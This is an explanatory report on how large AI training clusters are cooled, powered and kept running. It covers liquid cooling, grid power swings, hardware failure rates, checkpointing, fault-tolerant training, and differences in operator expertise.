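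In a liquid-cooled rack, a metal cold plate sits on each chip, and coolant runs through narrow channels inside it. The warm coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit, where it passes its heat to a loop of building water. The two loops don't mix, so the coolant in the servers can be cleaner than the building water. The building loop releases its heat outdoors in one of several ways. Dry coolers blow air over the pipes. Cooling towers evaporate some of the water to cool the rest. Chillers use refrigeration, which takes more electricity but can make the water colder than the outside air.

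Evaporative cooling saves electricity but consumes water. Removing 100 MW of heat this way takes about 3,600 cubic metres of water a day. Lack of access to water can stop a project. Song and colleagues report that in 2026 a utility authority near Detroit suspended one data center's water supply for 12 months.

Meta used liquid-cooled chips in buildings made for air cooling. It spread each group of 72 GPUs over two racks, with a power budget of about 49 kW per rack, and placed two cooling racks beside each one. Coolant carries heat from the chips to the cooling racks, where fans blow it into the room. The room's air still has to remove all the heat, but the air passes through six racks instead of one. The cooling racks take up floor space and use power equal to about 3% of the servers', but they allowed Meta to build a frontier cluster without a new type of building.

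Liquid cooling also doesn't replace air cooling completely. In Meta's racks, at least 90% of the planned power goes to liquid-cooled parts, but drives and some network equipment still need fans. Weather can also affect performance. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because the GPUs adjusted their speed in the midday heat, according to its 2024 report.

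### What goes wrong in a coolant loop

Coolant can leak onto running electronics. Each server has its own hoses and couplings so that technicians can remove it, which gives a rack many joints that can fail. Operators install leak sensors and valves that shut off part of the cooling loop, but closing a valve also stops the servers on that part.

Rust, loose particles or bacteria in the coolant can also block a cold plate's channels over time, since these can be narrower than a millimetre. To prevent blockages, operators filter the coolant, add chemicals against corrosion and bacterial growth, and avoid combinations of metals that corrode each other.

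Coolant can also flow unevenly. More of it takes the paths with the least resistance, so servers close to the pump may get too much and distant ones too little. If a server gets half the intended flow, the same heat goes into half as much coolant, whose temperature rises by 20 °C instead of 10 °C. A chip that gets too hot slows down, which slows the whole training job. Technicians correct this by adjusting valves until every branch gets the flow it needs.

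If the pumps stop, 50 litres of coolant serving a 120 kW rack will warm by 20 °C in about 35 seconds. A generator may take most of that time to start, so the pumps need battery power, as the servers do.

The winter outage at Abilene in early 2026 was a much larger failure, and it happened even though an experienced contractor had been hired. Freezing weather is a particular danger to outdoor water pipes and cooling equipment. Tom's Hardware reported that the outage took several buildings offline, and separately that reliability problems had also strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe.

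### Testing a hall before use

Builders usually test a data hall in stages. Manufacturers test the large equipment at the factory, and the builder checks it again after installation. For liquid cooling, workers flush the pipes to remove metal filings and dirt, pressurize them to find leaks, and measure the flow in each branch. They then run the power and cooling systems separately.

In the last stage, technicians test everything together. Before the expensive servers arrive, they connect load banks, which are large heaters that use as much power and give off as much heat as the servers will. They then cut the grid supply to check that the batteries take over, the generators start and the coolant keeps moving. They also switch off individual pumps and chillers to see whether the spares can carry the load.

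Load banks draw steady power, so they miss some of the behaviour that matters most at AI sites, where servers' electronic power supplies react within milliseconds to changes in the grid's voltage. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, therefore wants tests with the real computers in place. In May 2026 it issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, asking grid companies to test new data centers at full load and at no load where possible. The alert also asks for tests with the voltage 10% above and 10% below normal while the computers are running, and for repeat tests when a site changes significantly, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.

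NERC found from responses to an earlier alert that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for large computing sites. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the new alert's advice, but NERC planned to write binding standards by the end of 2026. Those standards could take effect in 2027 if the federal regulator approves them, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

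### Why a whole site's power rises and falls together

An ordinary cloud data center runs many small jobs that start and stop at different times, so its total power use changes slowly. In a training run, all the chips compute and exchange gradients in step. They also pause together to save a checkpoint (a copy of the run's state from which training can restart) and stop together when a fault interrupts the run.

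An H100's power can fall by about 80% almost instantly when it stops computing. Jensen and colleagues give the example of a 50,000-GPU job that uses 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. This counts only the GPUs and assumes they all pause completely, so it is close to the largest swing such a job could cause. Overlapping communication with computation makes the swings smaller, and Ardestani and colleagues found that different GPUs' power peaks are a few milliseconds apart.

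Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100s and reported sudden swings in power use of tens of megawatts, which strained the limits of the grid. Sites are now much larger. If a single job used all 824 MW at Abilene and its load fell by half, demand would drop by more than 400 MW. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) compares the sudden loss of one large computing site to the loss of a large power plant.

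Power plants cannot follow such changes. A grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment, and a fast gas turbine can change its output by only 10–20 MW per minute. If demand changes faster, the grid's voltage and frequency move away from their normal values. Repeated swings also strain equipment because they heat transformers unevenly and can shake turbines at one of their natural frequencies, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026). At a large campus, all of these swings pass through one substation.

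Disturbances can also start on the grid and affect data centers. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia led data centers using 1.5 GW to disconnect at the same moment, leaving the grid with a large surplus of power. They disconnected because their protection systems all reacted to the same voltage dip, not because of training. A gigawatt AI campus could cause a similar surplus on its own.

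### How operators and grids handle the swings

The simplest remedy is to keep the chips busy. Meta runs a program on every GPU that does useless calculations when the training job pauses and yields the chip when the job needs it. The program can draw up to 800 watts per GPU. On a cluster that filled the whole site, it removed the power swings caused by training and slowed the work by less than 3%. But it wastes electricity, and could draw 66 MW if it ran on all 83,000 GPUs at once. Engineers considered running it only when power dropped, but their sensors were too slow, and the change would have required major alterations to the training software.

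Hardware can store the energy instead. Nvidia builds capacitors, which charge and discharge very quickly, into the power supplies of its GB300 racks, but they can only smooth changes lasting up to about 60 milliseconds. For longer changes, *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes how the chip's built-in software can raise power gradually at the start of a job and run a "power burner" at the end.

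Batteries can smooth power swings that last seconds or minutes. Suppose the 50,000-GPU job stops and its power falls by 28 MW, but the site may change its draw from the grid by only 10 MW per minute. The site has to keep drawing extra power for almost three minutes, and its batteries have to absorb about 0.65 megawatt-hours. One large battery at the substation could do this, but the swings would still run through the site's own wiring. Song and colleagues cite research that suggests using the UPS batteries, which otherwise sit idle almost all the time. But conventional UPS systems are not designed for this, and constant use would wear out their batteries sooner.

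Jensen and colleagues propose fitting each rack with a battery and an electrical filter to limit how quickly its power draw changes. If every rack keeps that rate below a set fraction of its maximum power, the whole site does too. The device needs no signal from the training software, so a software fault can't disable the protection. They tested a 10 kW prototype, less than a tenth of the power of one modern AI rack, and have not yet shown that the device works across a full cluster.

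Grid operators have started to set rules for how data centers draw power. The operator in the Canadian province of Alberta lets them change their power by up to 10 MW per minute, and Denmark's allows up to 60 MW per minute. Of nine grid operators that Song and colleagues compared, five require large sites to stay connected through brief voltage faults. NERC says in its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that it issued its May alert after demand at large sites had dropped or oscillated within seconds, too fast for grid staff to respond. A site that can't meet such rules may not get a connection. Jensen and colleagues report that some projects have already been refused because of the instability that training could cause.

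### Who supplies the skills

Most of this work is common to all large data centers, and a company with enough money can hire others to do it. Scientific supercomputers used liquid cooling before AI clusters did, and Google was already using water-cooled racks for its TPUs when Patel and Nishball wrote in 2024. The table shows the usual division of labour, though it varies by site.

| Work | New with AI clusters? | Usual supplier |
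|---|---|---|
| Substations, transformers, UPS and generators | No, but sites are larger | Grid companies, equipment makers and contractors |
| Chillers, cooling towers and building pipes | No | Equipment makers and contractors |
| Coolant loops for racks of 100 kW or more | Mostly new outside supercomputing | Rack and cooling makers, with contractors to install them |
| Choosing and adjusting chip power limits | Largely new | The operator's own staff |
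| Smoothing power swings | Yes | Chip and battery makers, and the operator's software staff |
| Testing how a site reacts to grid faults | New for most data centers | Grid companies and the site's owner |

How the work is divided depends largely on who has the information. A contractor such as Crusoe can build a substation without knowing what the computers will do. Setting a chip's power limit requires knowledge of the training software, the network and the load on every switchboard. Meta's own engineers handle all of these, but at a site like Abilene that knowledge is spread across at least three companies, which have to share it to get the same result.

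A newcomer without Meta's expertise would lose some output but could still run a cluster. Power swings are a harder problem because they can determine whether a site may connect to the grid. But a newcomer can buy much of the solution, such as Nvidia's power supplies or a battery at the substation, if it is willing to waste some electricity or pay for more storage than an expert would need.

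## Hardware failures and maintenance

Servers in a frontier cluster fail every day, even once the network, power and cooling are in place. The chips in an ordinary training run wait for each other, so one failure stops the whole run until the operator finds the fault, replaces the server and restarts training.

The usual measure of how well a cluster handles failures and maintenance is effective training time, the share of elapsed time in which a run makes useful progress. A run loses time saving checkpoints, restarting, and repeating work done since the last checkpoint.

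### Why failures multiply with size

If parts fail independently, their failure rates add up. Suppose a cluster has N identical parts, each of which lasts m hours on average. The cluster then has N/m failures per hour, so:

mean time between failures = m ÷ N

In *MCCL*, Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026) repeat a common example in which the link between each GPU's network card and its switch lasts 5 years (43,800 hours) on average. With 100,000 links, one would fail about every 26 minutes on average.

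Real links are probably better than that. Alibaba found that 0.057% of these links failed per month, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026), whose author promotes an alternative to standard Ethernet. At that rate, 100,000 links would have 57 failures a month, or one about every 13 hours. But links also "flap", or drop out briefly and recover. An industry presentation that Borrill reproduces assumes that an optical transceiver flaps once every 300,000 hours, about 33 times as often as it fails for good. A network that spreads its packets over many paths, like the one OpenAI and Microsoft use, can often keep a job running through either kind of fault.

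Links are one of many parts that can fail, so operators usually count failures per server. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested the 1/N rule on 11 months of data from two of Meta's research clusters. The clusters had about 16,000 and 8,000 A100s (the Nvidia generation before the H100) and ran 4 million jobs. On the larger cluster, jobs on 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures. Jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 7.9 hours, close to the 8.9 hours the rule predicts.

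Kokolis and colleagues projected a failure every 1.8 hours for jobs using 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes for jobs using 131,072. The largest jobs in their data used about 4,000 GPUs.

Failures can be treated as independent only on average, because some share a cause. The larger cluster's failure rate varied from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 servers per day during the study. A driver bug caused many of the failures in late 2023, and a handful of servers with bad network links caused a peak the following summer. The rate also seemed to rise whenever engineers added a new health check, because the check detected faults that had probably existed already.

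### What operators have measured

Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024 remains the best-known case of hardware failures in a large training run. In 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and GPU problems alone accounted for 59% of all the interruptions. Effective training time was still above 90% of elapsed time.

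*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 95–97% effective training time. Hardware again caused 78% of the interruptions. Faulty GPU computation, previously the top cause, had fallen to 7%, partly because Meta had started removing faulty GPUs more quickly. GPU memory was now the largest cause, at 23%.

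The table converts Meta's measurements to a common rate and applies the 1/N rule to a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with 8 GPUs per server.

| Cluster or run | GPUs | Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Implied time between failures at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger research cluster | 16,000 | 6.5 | 18 minutes |
| Smaller research cluster | 8,000 | 2.3 | 49 minutes |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.8 | 30 minutes |
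| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | 2.3 | 50 minutes |

The counts are not fully comparable, because those for the two training runs cover every unexpected interruption, even software bugs, while those for the research clusters cover only failures that engineers could link to a server or a failed health check. Even so, the same company's rates differ by a factor of almost three. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that heavier workloads may have worn out GPUs faster on the larger research cluster, where technicians also replaced them about three times as often.

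ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has published the most detailed account outside Meta. Its ByteRobust system detects and handles failures automatically. In three months, it caught 38,236 explicit failures, which come with a clear error message or exit code, and 5,948 implicit ones, such as jobs that hang or slow down. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists 39,687 explicit and 6,096 implicit incidents. If both counts cover the same period, ByteRobust caught about 96% of the explicit incidents and 98% of the implicit ones.

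These failures come from 778,135 jobs of all sizes, and many were unrelated to hardware. In jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, for example, the developers' code caused 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses in one month. Deliberate restarts, mostly to change the code or data, made up 17% of all incidents.

ByteDance's best result was 97% effective training time over three months, in a single job on 9,600 GPUs. Meta reached about the same level with more than three times as many GPUs, which is harder because failures happen more often. So ordinary stop-and-restart recovery can work well at tens of thousands of GPUs, and at least one Chinese operator can do it well at around 10,000.

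### From a failure to a restart

**Detection.** A crash usually produces an error message within about a minute, but a hang produces none, and Nvidia's communication library can take 30 or 60 minutes to time out. ByteRobust therefore also monitors network traffic and starts a diagnosis if a job has sent no data for 10 minutes.

ByteDance takes 2 to 15 minutes to find the faulty server after an explicit failure, but in one case engineers searching by hand took more than an hour and a half to find the source of a hang. Hangs are harder to trace because when one GPU stops, all the others wait for it and look stuck too, so the GPU that reports a timeout is often healthy.

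Meta wrote a tool that collects records from every GPU and works out which ones are waiting for which, since the end of the chain is usually where the problem is. Engineers tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures. It identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and gave a short list that included it in the rest. The test jobs used only hundreds of GPUs, although the tool also runs on jobs with 32,000 or more and takes less than five seconds.

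ByteDance removes suspect machines quickly rather than first identifying exactly which ones are faulty. When a job hangs, its ByteRobust software compares the instruction that each process has reached. Most healthy machines are at the same point, so the software removes the whole group of machines that contains the exceptions. In one case it removed six machines, and several days of testing later showed that two of them had defective GPUs. The four good machines sat idle during the tests, but thousands of others could return to work.

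When a server fails, a training run normally needs a replacement, because developers tune how they divide the model to suit an exact number of chips. Operators therefore keep spares. Alibaba reserves 6% of the GPUs in each section of its network, according to *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2024), and Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in a cluster of 24,000.

ByteDance calculates how many machines are likely to fail at the same time and keeps enough spares for 99% of cases. By that method, a cluster with 12,500 servers and 81 failures a day would need about 100 spares, less than 1% of its servers, if each repair took a day. The spares have already passed their tests and loaded their software, so they can join a run quickly.

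Lao and colleagues report that restarting a production job on 8,192 GPUs at a large cloud provider took an average of 6.5 minutes, even though an automated system handled the recovery. Stopping the old job took 0.5 minutes, assigning new servers 1.5, loading the checkpoint 1.6, and connecting the GPUs to one another 1.1. Warming up, which includes compiling code and loading data, took the remaining 1.8 minutes.

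Some of these steps take longer on larger clusters. Meta took 17 seconds to connect 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds to connect 98,000, even with its improved communication software. The first training step after a restart can also take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one. Salpekar and colleagues found that a full restart at this scale took up to 10 minutes, despite a lot of work to shorten it.

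### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving a checkpoint too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Suppose each save pauses training for s minutes, the run saves every T minutes, and failures come every M minutes on average. Saving takes up about s/T of the time. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so it costs T/2 minutes of work every M minutes, or T/2M of the time. The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal:

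T = √(2 × s × M)

This is Young's rule, from 1974. At the best interval, the run loses about √(2s/M) of its time. The table shows the results for failures every 3 hours, as with Llama 3, and every 30 minutes, as Llama 3's failure rate implies for 100,000 GPUs.

| Time to save | Failures every 3 hours | Failures every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Save every 42 minutes, lose 24% | Save every 17 minutes, lose 58% |
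| 10 seconds | Save every 7.7 minutes, lose 4% | Save every 3.2 minutes, lose 11% |

The 58% is a rough figure, because the rule assumes that saves are much more frequent than failures. But it shows that five-minute saves, which Kokolis and colleagues assumed for Meta's research clusters, are far too slow for a frontier cluster. Even for a job on 12,000 GPUs, they calculated that Meta would have to cut each save to around 10 seconds, or its failure rate from 6.5 to about 1, to reach 90% effective training time.

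Operators have since made saving much faster. ByteRobust copies each chip's state into the server's ordinary memory while the chip keeps computing. It sends a second copy to another server, chosen so that removing a whole group of machines never destroys both copies. It can do this after every training step and slows training by less than 0.9%, so operators repeat very little work after a failure.

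Faster saving doesn't shorten restarts, however. A 10-minute restart takes up another 6% of the time with failures every 3 hours, and 33% with failures every 30 minutes. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from American universities and Argonne National Laboratory, uses a version of Young's rule that includes restart time. With 10-second saves, 10-minute restarts and failures every 30 minutes, it gives a best interval between saves of 3.8 minutes instead of 3.2, which hardly changes the time lost. Once saving is fast, an operator of a very large cluster can gain much more from restarting less often, or from restarting only part of the run.

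### Slow hardware

A chip or link that runs slowly can do more damage than one that crashes, because nothing stops and no alarm goes off. Overheating, a worn optical part, or other programs running on the same server can cause the slowdown.

Such slowdowns are common. Lao and colleagues cite a study in which they affected 60% of Alibaba's large training jobs and made jobs take 35% longer on average. At ByteDance, slow machines delayed 42.5% of training jobs by at least 10%. Ferrero and colleagues cite a separate finding that slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. Some faults go unnoticed unless someone checks for them. Borrill describes how the connection between a card and its server can drop to less than a tenth of its normal speed without triggering an error.

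A slow GPU is hard to find because every GPU's speed drops at once. Meta's tool compares how long each GPU spends in collective communications. Healthy GPUs arrive early and wait, while the slow one arrives last and barely waits, so the GPU with the shortest communication time is usually the problem. ByteRobust instead compares what the processes are doing every 10 seconds, and after five rounds it removes the group of machines that has stood out most often.

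Another approach is to keep the slow part and send less data through it. Ferrero and colleagues built software that measures the speed of each path during normal training and changes the communication pattern when one slows down. In simulations with slow links, training was at best five times as fast as with a fixed pattern, but they tested the complete system on only 8 GPUs.

### Silent data corruption

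Some faulty chips give wrong answers without reporting an error, a problem called silent data corruption. It spreads quickly in training, because an all-reduce adds the wrong numbers to those from the other chips and sends every chip the result. By the time someone notices that the model's error has jumped, or that a value is no longer a valid number, every copy of the model contains the mistake.

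In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, 37 of 678 interruptions involved corrupted or invalid numbers, and Meta traced all 37 to seven servers. Each of these investigations took between several hours and several days, while automated systems dealt with most other failures. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped to more than 10 million. Engineers worked out which server had held them and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

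Meta looks for such servers by running a short training job on each one with the same data and all randomness switched off. Healthy servers should all produce identical results. ByteDance uses a similar test, but some faults appear only under the exact conditions of the original job. One fault took more than eight hours of stress testing to find.

For the most stubborn cases, ByteDance reruns a smaller version of the job on groups of machines. Suppose 24 machines are numbered 0 to 23. Engineers first divide them into six groups of four consecutive machines, and the job fails on machines 12 to 15. They then regroup the machines by remainder after division by 6, and the job fails on machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups. Two rounds are enough to find one bad machine, as long as the fault shows up both times. In 19 large jobs, ByteDance needed this method for only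 1.2% of failures.

These counts include only corruption that someone noticed. Kokolis and colleagues say corruption rarely led to complaints from users of Meta's research clusters, which could mean that it was rare or that small errors went unnoticed.

### What technicians do

Software handles most failures before anyone touches a server. On Meta's research clusters, health checks run every five minutes. If a check finds a serious fault, such as a GPU that no longer responds, the scheduler immediately removes the server and restarts the job elsewhere. For milder faults, it waits for the job to finish before removing the server. The server can return only when it passes every check. During 54 days of Llama 3 training, staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

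But someone still has to repair the hardware. The failure rates above imply roughly 30 to 80 failures a day in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. A reboot fixes some of these. For others, a technician may push a loose card back into place, clean the end of an optical fibre, or replace a transceiver or memory module. If that doesn't work, the server or part goes back to its supplier.

The hardest servers to repair are those that pass their tests and then fail again. Meta's engineers call them lemons. Kokolis and colleagues identified suspects from four weeks of records, such as repair tickets and failed jobs, and found 40 lemons in the two clusters. The most common causes were faulty GPUs (28%), memory modules (21%) and connections inside the server (15%). The 24 lemons in the larger cluster were 1.2% of its servers but affected 13% of daily jobs. Removing lemons cut the share of large jobs that failed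 from 14% to 4%. An operator could do this without special hardware, but would need good records and someone to study them.

Planned maintenance also interrupts training. Work such as firmware and operating system updates interrupted Llama 3's training at least once a day. ByteDance saves some time by delaying non-urgent code changes for up to 24 hours, so that it can apply them when a failure forces the job to restart anyway.

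Newer hardware could make repairs more disruptive. Kokolis and colleagues expect that repairing Nvidia's GB200 systems will mean taking a whole rack out of service instead of one server. A fault in one part could then idle 72 GPUs instead of 8, and technicians may also have to disconnect coolant hoses.

### Keeping the healthy part running

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. If each failure stopped all the GPUs for 10 minutes, only 8 of every 18 minutes would be useful, an effective training time of 44%. The true figure would be lower, because this calculation leaves out the work that the run has to repeat.

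Their solution, FT-HSDP, builds on the fact that a large run already contains many copies of the model, or replicas. In their test, 98,304 H100s in four buildings formed 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each. If a GPU fails, only its own replica stops, and the other 11 carry on. A recovery then goes as follows:

1. The healthy replicas notice that one has stopped responding. They wait 60 seconds before they treat it as failed, since a normal step takes about 20.
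2. They drop it from the all-reduce, repeat the interrupted step if necessary, and continue with 11 replicas.
3. The failed replica gets a spare server and restarts on its own.
4. It copies the latest state of the model from the healthy replicas while they compute the next step.
5. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero. It then receives the same total as everyone else and makes the same update, so all 12 replicas are identical again.

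The second step required new communication software. Nvidia's library expects a fixed set of participants, so changing one normally means reconnecting all of them. In Meta's version, the server's ordinary processor controls the set of participants, while the GPUs still move the data. It was about as fast as Nvidia's in tests on up to 16 GPUs. When nothing failed, the whole run was as fast with FT-HSDP as without it.

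Salpekar and colleagues report that the method cut the stall per failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective training time from 44% to 80%. They calculated both percentages from the length of the stalls and did not measure them over a long run. The arithmetic is close to right. Losing 3 minutes out of every 18 leaves 83%, and running with 11 of 12 replicas for another 7 minutes brings this down to 80%.

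The 3-minute figure is also optimistic. When engineers deliberately stopped a replica, the others stalled for about 3 minutes, then for another 100 seconds when it rejoined, or about 4.7 minutes in total. Half of the first stall came from a bug and from software that smooths the site's power use. Meta fixed the bug and found a way around the other delay, which should bring the total down to about 3 minutes, but it had not yet repeated the test.

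The assumed failure rate matters even more. A failure every 18 minutes matches Meta's less reliable research cluster, but the 32,000-GPU job implies only one every 50 minutes. The table shows effective training time under both assumptions.

| Recovery method | Failure every 18 minutes | Failure every 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Restart everything (10-minute stall) | 44% | 80% |
| FT-HSDP as measured (4.7-minute stall) | 72% | 90% |
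| FT-HSDP with expected fixes (3-minute stall) | 80% | 93% |

FT-HSDP helps in every case, but a cluster with reliable hardware could manage without it. At the lower failure rate, a company that restarted everything after each failure would get about 86% as much training done as one using FT-HSDP.

Even with this method, one broken GPU takes 8,191 others out of the run while its replica recovers. Smaller replicas would reduce that loss, but each replica has to hold the complete model, so its GPUs would need more memory. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas and moved some of the data into the servers' ordinary memory. A GPU takes about 60 milliseconds to fetch each gigabyte from there.

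Training also changes slightly, because the model learns from less data in steps where a replica is missing. Salpekar and colleagues tested the effect by removing replicas from runs on 256 GPUs, with models that used 3 billion parameters at a time. Progress fluctuated for a while, but the final models were about as good as those from uninterrupted runs. They say this may not hold for much larger models, and argue that almost nobody can afford to run the comparison at full scale.

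Other groups are trying different solutions to the same problem. Decoupled DiLoCo, Google's method for training across sites, also lets the rest of a run continue when one part fails. Lao and colleagues prepare a spare machine in the background to take over from a failed one, which cut the interruption to about 20 seconds on 1,024 GPUs. Lee and colleagues have each group of chips hold some of the others' data, so that the remaining groups can fill in for a failed one. This takes two to three times as much computation, and they tested it only in simulation. *FAILBENCH* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) compared eight recovery methods and found that none was best for every way of dividing the work, but it tested them on a cluster of just 8 older GPUs.

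Testing at full scale is hard even for Meta. Its engineers ran FT-HSDP on 98,000 GPUs once, for a short time, and had to wait until that many were free again to check their fixes. To find problems earlier, they built a simulator that runs on ordinary processors. In simulation, the replicas needed 9 seconds to agree on which of them were healthy, and the engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the GPUs were available. A company without a frontier cluster could build a similar simulator, but it could not find the faults that appear only on 100,000 real GPUs.

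## How scarce the expertise is

Few companies have had to keep 100,000 chips working together. This may be because few people know how, or because few companies can get the chips, money and electricity to try.

If expertise is the main barrier, some companies with plenty of chips and money should still fail to get large clusters working, and experienced operators should be able to charge much more than others. If chips, money and electricity are the main barrier, a newcomer that has all three should be able to buy the help it needs and start within months, though its lack of skill would waste computing power.

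The evidence fits the second explanation better, both for building a cluster and for running one with thousands of chips. There is less evidence about a single training run on 100,000 chips, because few newcomers have tried one and those few publish little about how it went.

### Same chips, different clusters

Companies that rent clusters report large differences between operators. Yi Tay left Google to help start Reka, a small AI company that rented clusters of hundreds to thousands of chips from several providers. Tay (2024) recalls in *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup* that some clusters had only minor problems, while others failed every few hours because of bad cables or faulty GPUs. Some had reliable servers but such slow storage that saving a checkpoint timed out. Quality varied even between clusters from the same provider, and Reka couldn't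 tell in advance what it would get.

At Google, by contrast, someone accidentally left a 20-billion-parameter model training on TPUs for a month, and the run never failed. Tay thought a GPU cluster would have failed within days. He suspected that the hardware team's skill mattered more than the type of chip, but his comparison can't separate the two.

Reka lost time and computing power to bad operators but trained its models anyway. It wrote its own monitoring and checkpointing tools, installed its own file system, and by Tay's account matched GPT-3.5 in less than a year.

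Large renters still had similar complaints in 2026. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, a conference talk based on two years of managing such fleets, Hoffman and Smith (2026) argue that hyperscalers sell capacity as if it were uniform. They say the hardware varies and renters can't see some of the conditions that affect it. Both work for Nvidia, so unfamiliarity with the chips can't explain their difficulties.

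The broadest comparison of operators is ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis' rating of companies that rent out GPUs. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) assesses providers on ten criteria: security, lifecycle (how easy a cluster is to set up, expand and leave), orchestration (the software that assigns jobs to machines), storage, networking, reliability, monitoring, pricing, partnerships and availability. The table shows how many providers are in each tier, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews*.

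| Tier | Providers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 1 | CoreWeave |
| Gold | 5 | Nebius, Oracle, Microsoft, Crusoe, Fluidstack |
| Silver | 12 | Google, Amazon, Lambda |
| Bronze | 19 | IBM, DigitalOcean |
| Underperforming | 22 | OVHcloud, Hetzner |
| Unavailable for testing | 26 | Alibaba, Mistral |

Of the 59 providers that SemiAnalysis could assess, 22 did not meet its minimum standard. Some lacked very basic experience. A few first installed Slurm, a common program for scheduling jobs, only about a week before they handed over a cluster for testing.

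A smaller update in April 2026, *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026), found more serious gaps. It reports that two providers, FPT in Vietnam and Ori in London, had set up their networks so badly that a tester could see other customers' machines. At Ori, the testers also simulated a hardware failure, and 18 hours later the system had neither raised an alert nor replaced the server.

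However, ClusterMAX is a poor guide to who could run a frontier cluster. Each test lasts about five days, too short to measure reliability over a long training run, and the rating also counts prices and ease of use. Google and Amazon received only Silver, although both own frontier clusters. Nebius received Gold, but Epoch AI's June 2026 count lists no site above 100,000 H100e where Nebius owns the chips.

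SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells price data and cost models for GPU clouds, and its ratings would be of little use if all clouds were alike. It has said that no client's payments affect the ratings (Patel, Chen and Nishball 2025, *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*). CoreWeave, the top-rated company, uses its result in advertising, for example in *SemiAnalysis’s Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating*. In June 2026 the November 2025 edition was still the current full rating, and SemiAnalysis was re-testing every provider for the next one, according to its *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*.

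### Newcomers and their helpers

xAI is the best-known example of a newcomer that built a frontier cluster quickly. In September 2024, little more than a year after the company's launch, its founder Elon Musk wrote that the team had brought Colossus 1 and its 100,000 H100s online in 122 days "from start to finish". The starting date is unclear. Counting back from his post gives early May, while Epoch AI dates the start of construction to April, and Fortune (2024) reported that xAI chose the Memphis site only in June. All three dates imply a very fast build. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, a study of the data center industry, found that large projects typically took less than a year if the builders followed best practices.

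xAI saved time by starting with an existing building, and it bought much of the experience it lacked. Supermicro, a server maker, says it supplied the liquid-cooled servers, the cold plates and the units that circulate the coolant. Nvidia supplied the Ethernet network. For electricity, xAI rented gas turbines from Solaris, a company that already owned a fleet of them. SemiAnalysis counted about 240 MW of these at the Colossus 1 site and reported that the two companies had formed a joint venture to own another 900 MW.

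Most public information about the construction of xAI's Colossus comes from companies with a reason to praise it. Supermicro sponsored even ServeTheHome's detailed tour, *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*. These accounts establish that a new company could assemble a frontier cluster in months, but they don't show how well the cluster ran.

Later reports suggest that xAI used its chips poorly. The usual measure is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the arithmetic a model needs per second divided by the chips' peak speed. Unlike effective training time, MFU also falls when working chips wait for data. The Information reported that xAI had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs and an MFU of around 11%. A researcher at a rival company said most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to exceed 40%. At 11%, a company needs 3.6 times as many chips as at 40% to do the same work.

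The 11% figure comes from one person who saw an internal memo. MFU also depends on the developer's code and the chips' workload, so an excellent operator could still have a low MFU. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Colossus 1's mixture of chip types had made it inefficient for training xAI's Grok models. A simpler possible reason it gave for renting the site to Anthropic was that Grok's users didn't need all the capacity.

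The AI company Imbue, which set up a smaller cluster, has published far more about what went wrong. Its *From bare metal to a 70B model* describes how a small team prepared 4,088 H100s in 511 servers and trained a 70-billion-parameter model on them. About 10% of the servers failed to start, mostly because of physical faults such as loose cables and broken power supplies. In about a quarter of all the servers, technicians had to reconnect fragile internal cables that earlier maintenance had probably disturbed.

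A worse problem was a mistake in the design of the network's top layer, which had left the 320 switches as eight separate networks instead of one. After rewiring the network, the engineers found that hot air was flowing back through gaps between the switches and overheating them. Many connections failed only under load, so the team wrote a program that sent as much data as possible through every port at once. They disabled or repaired the ports that failed.

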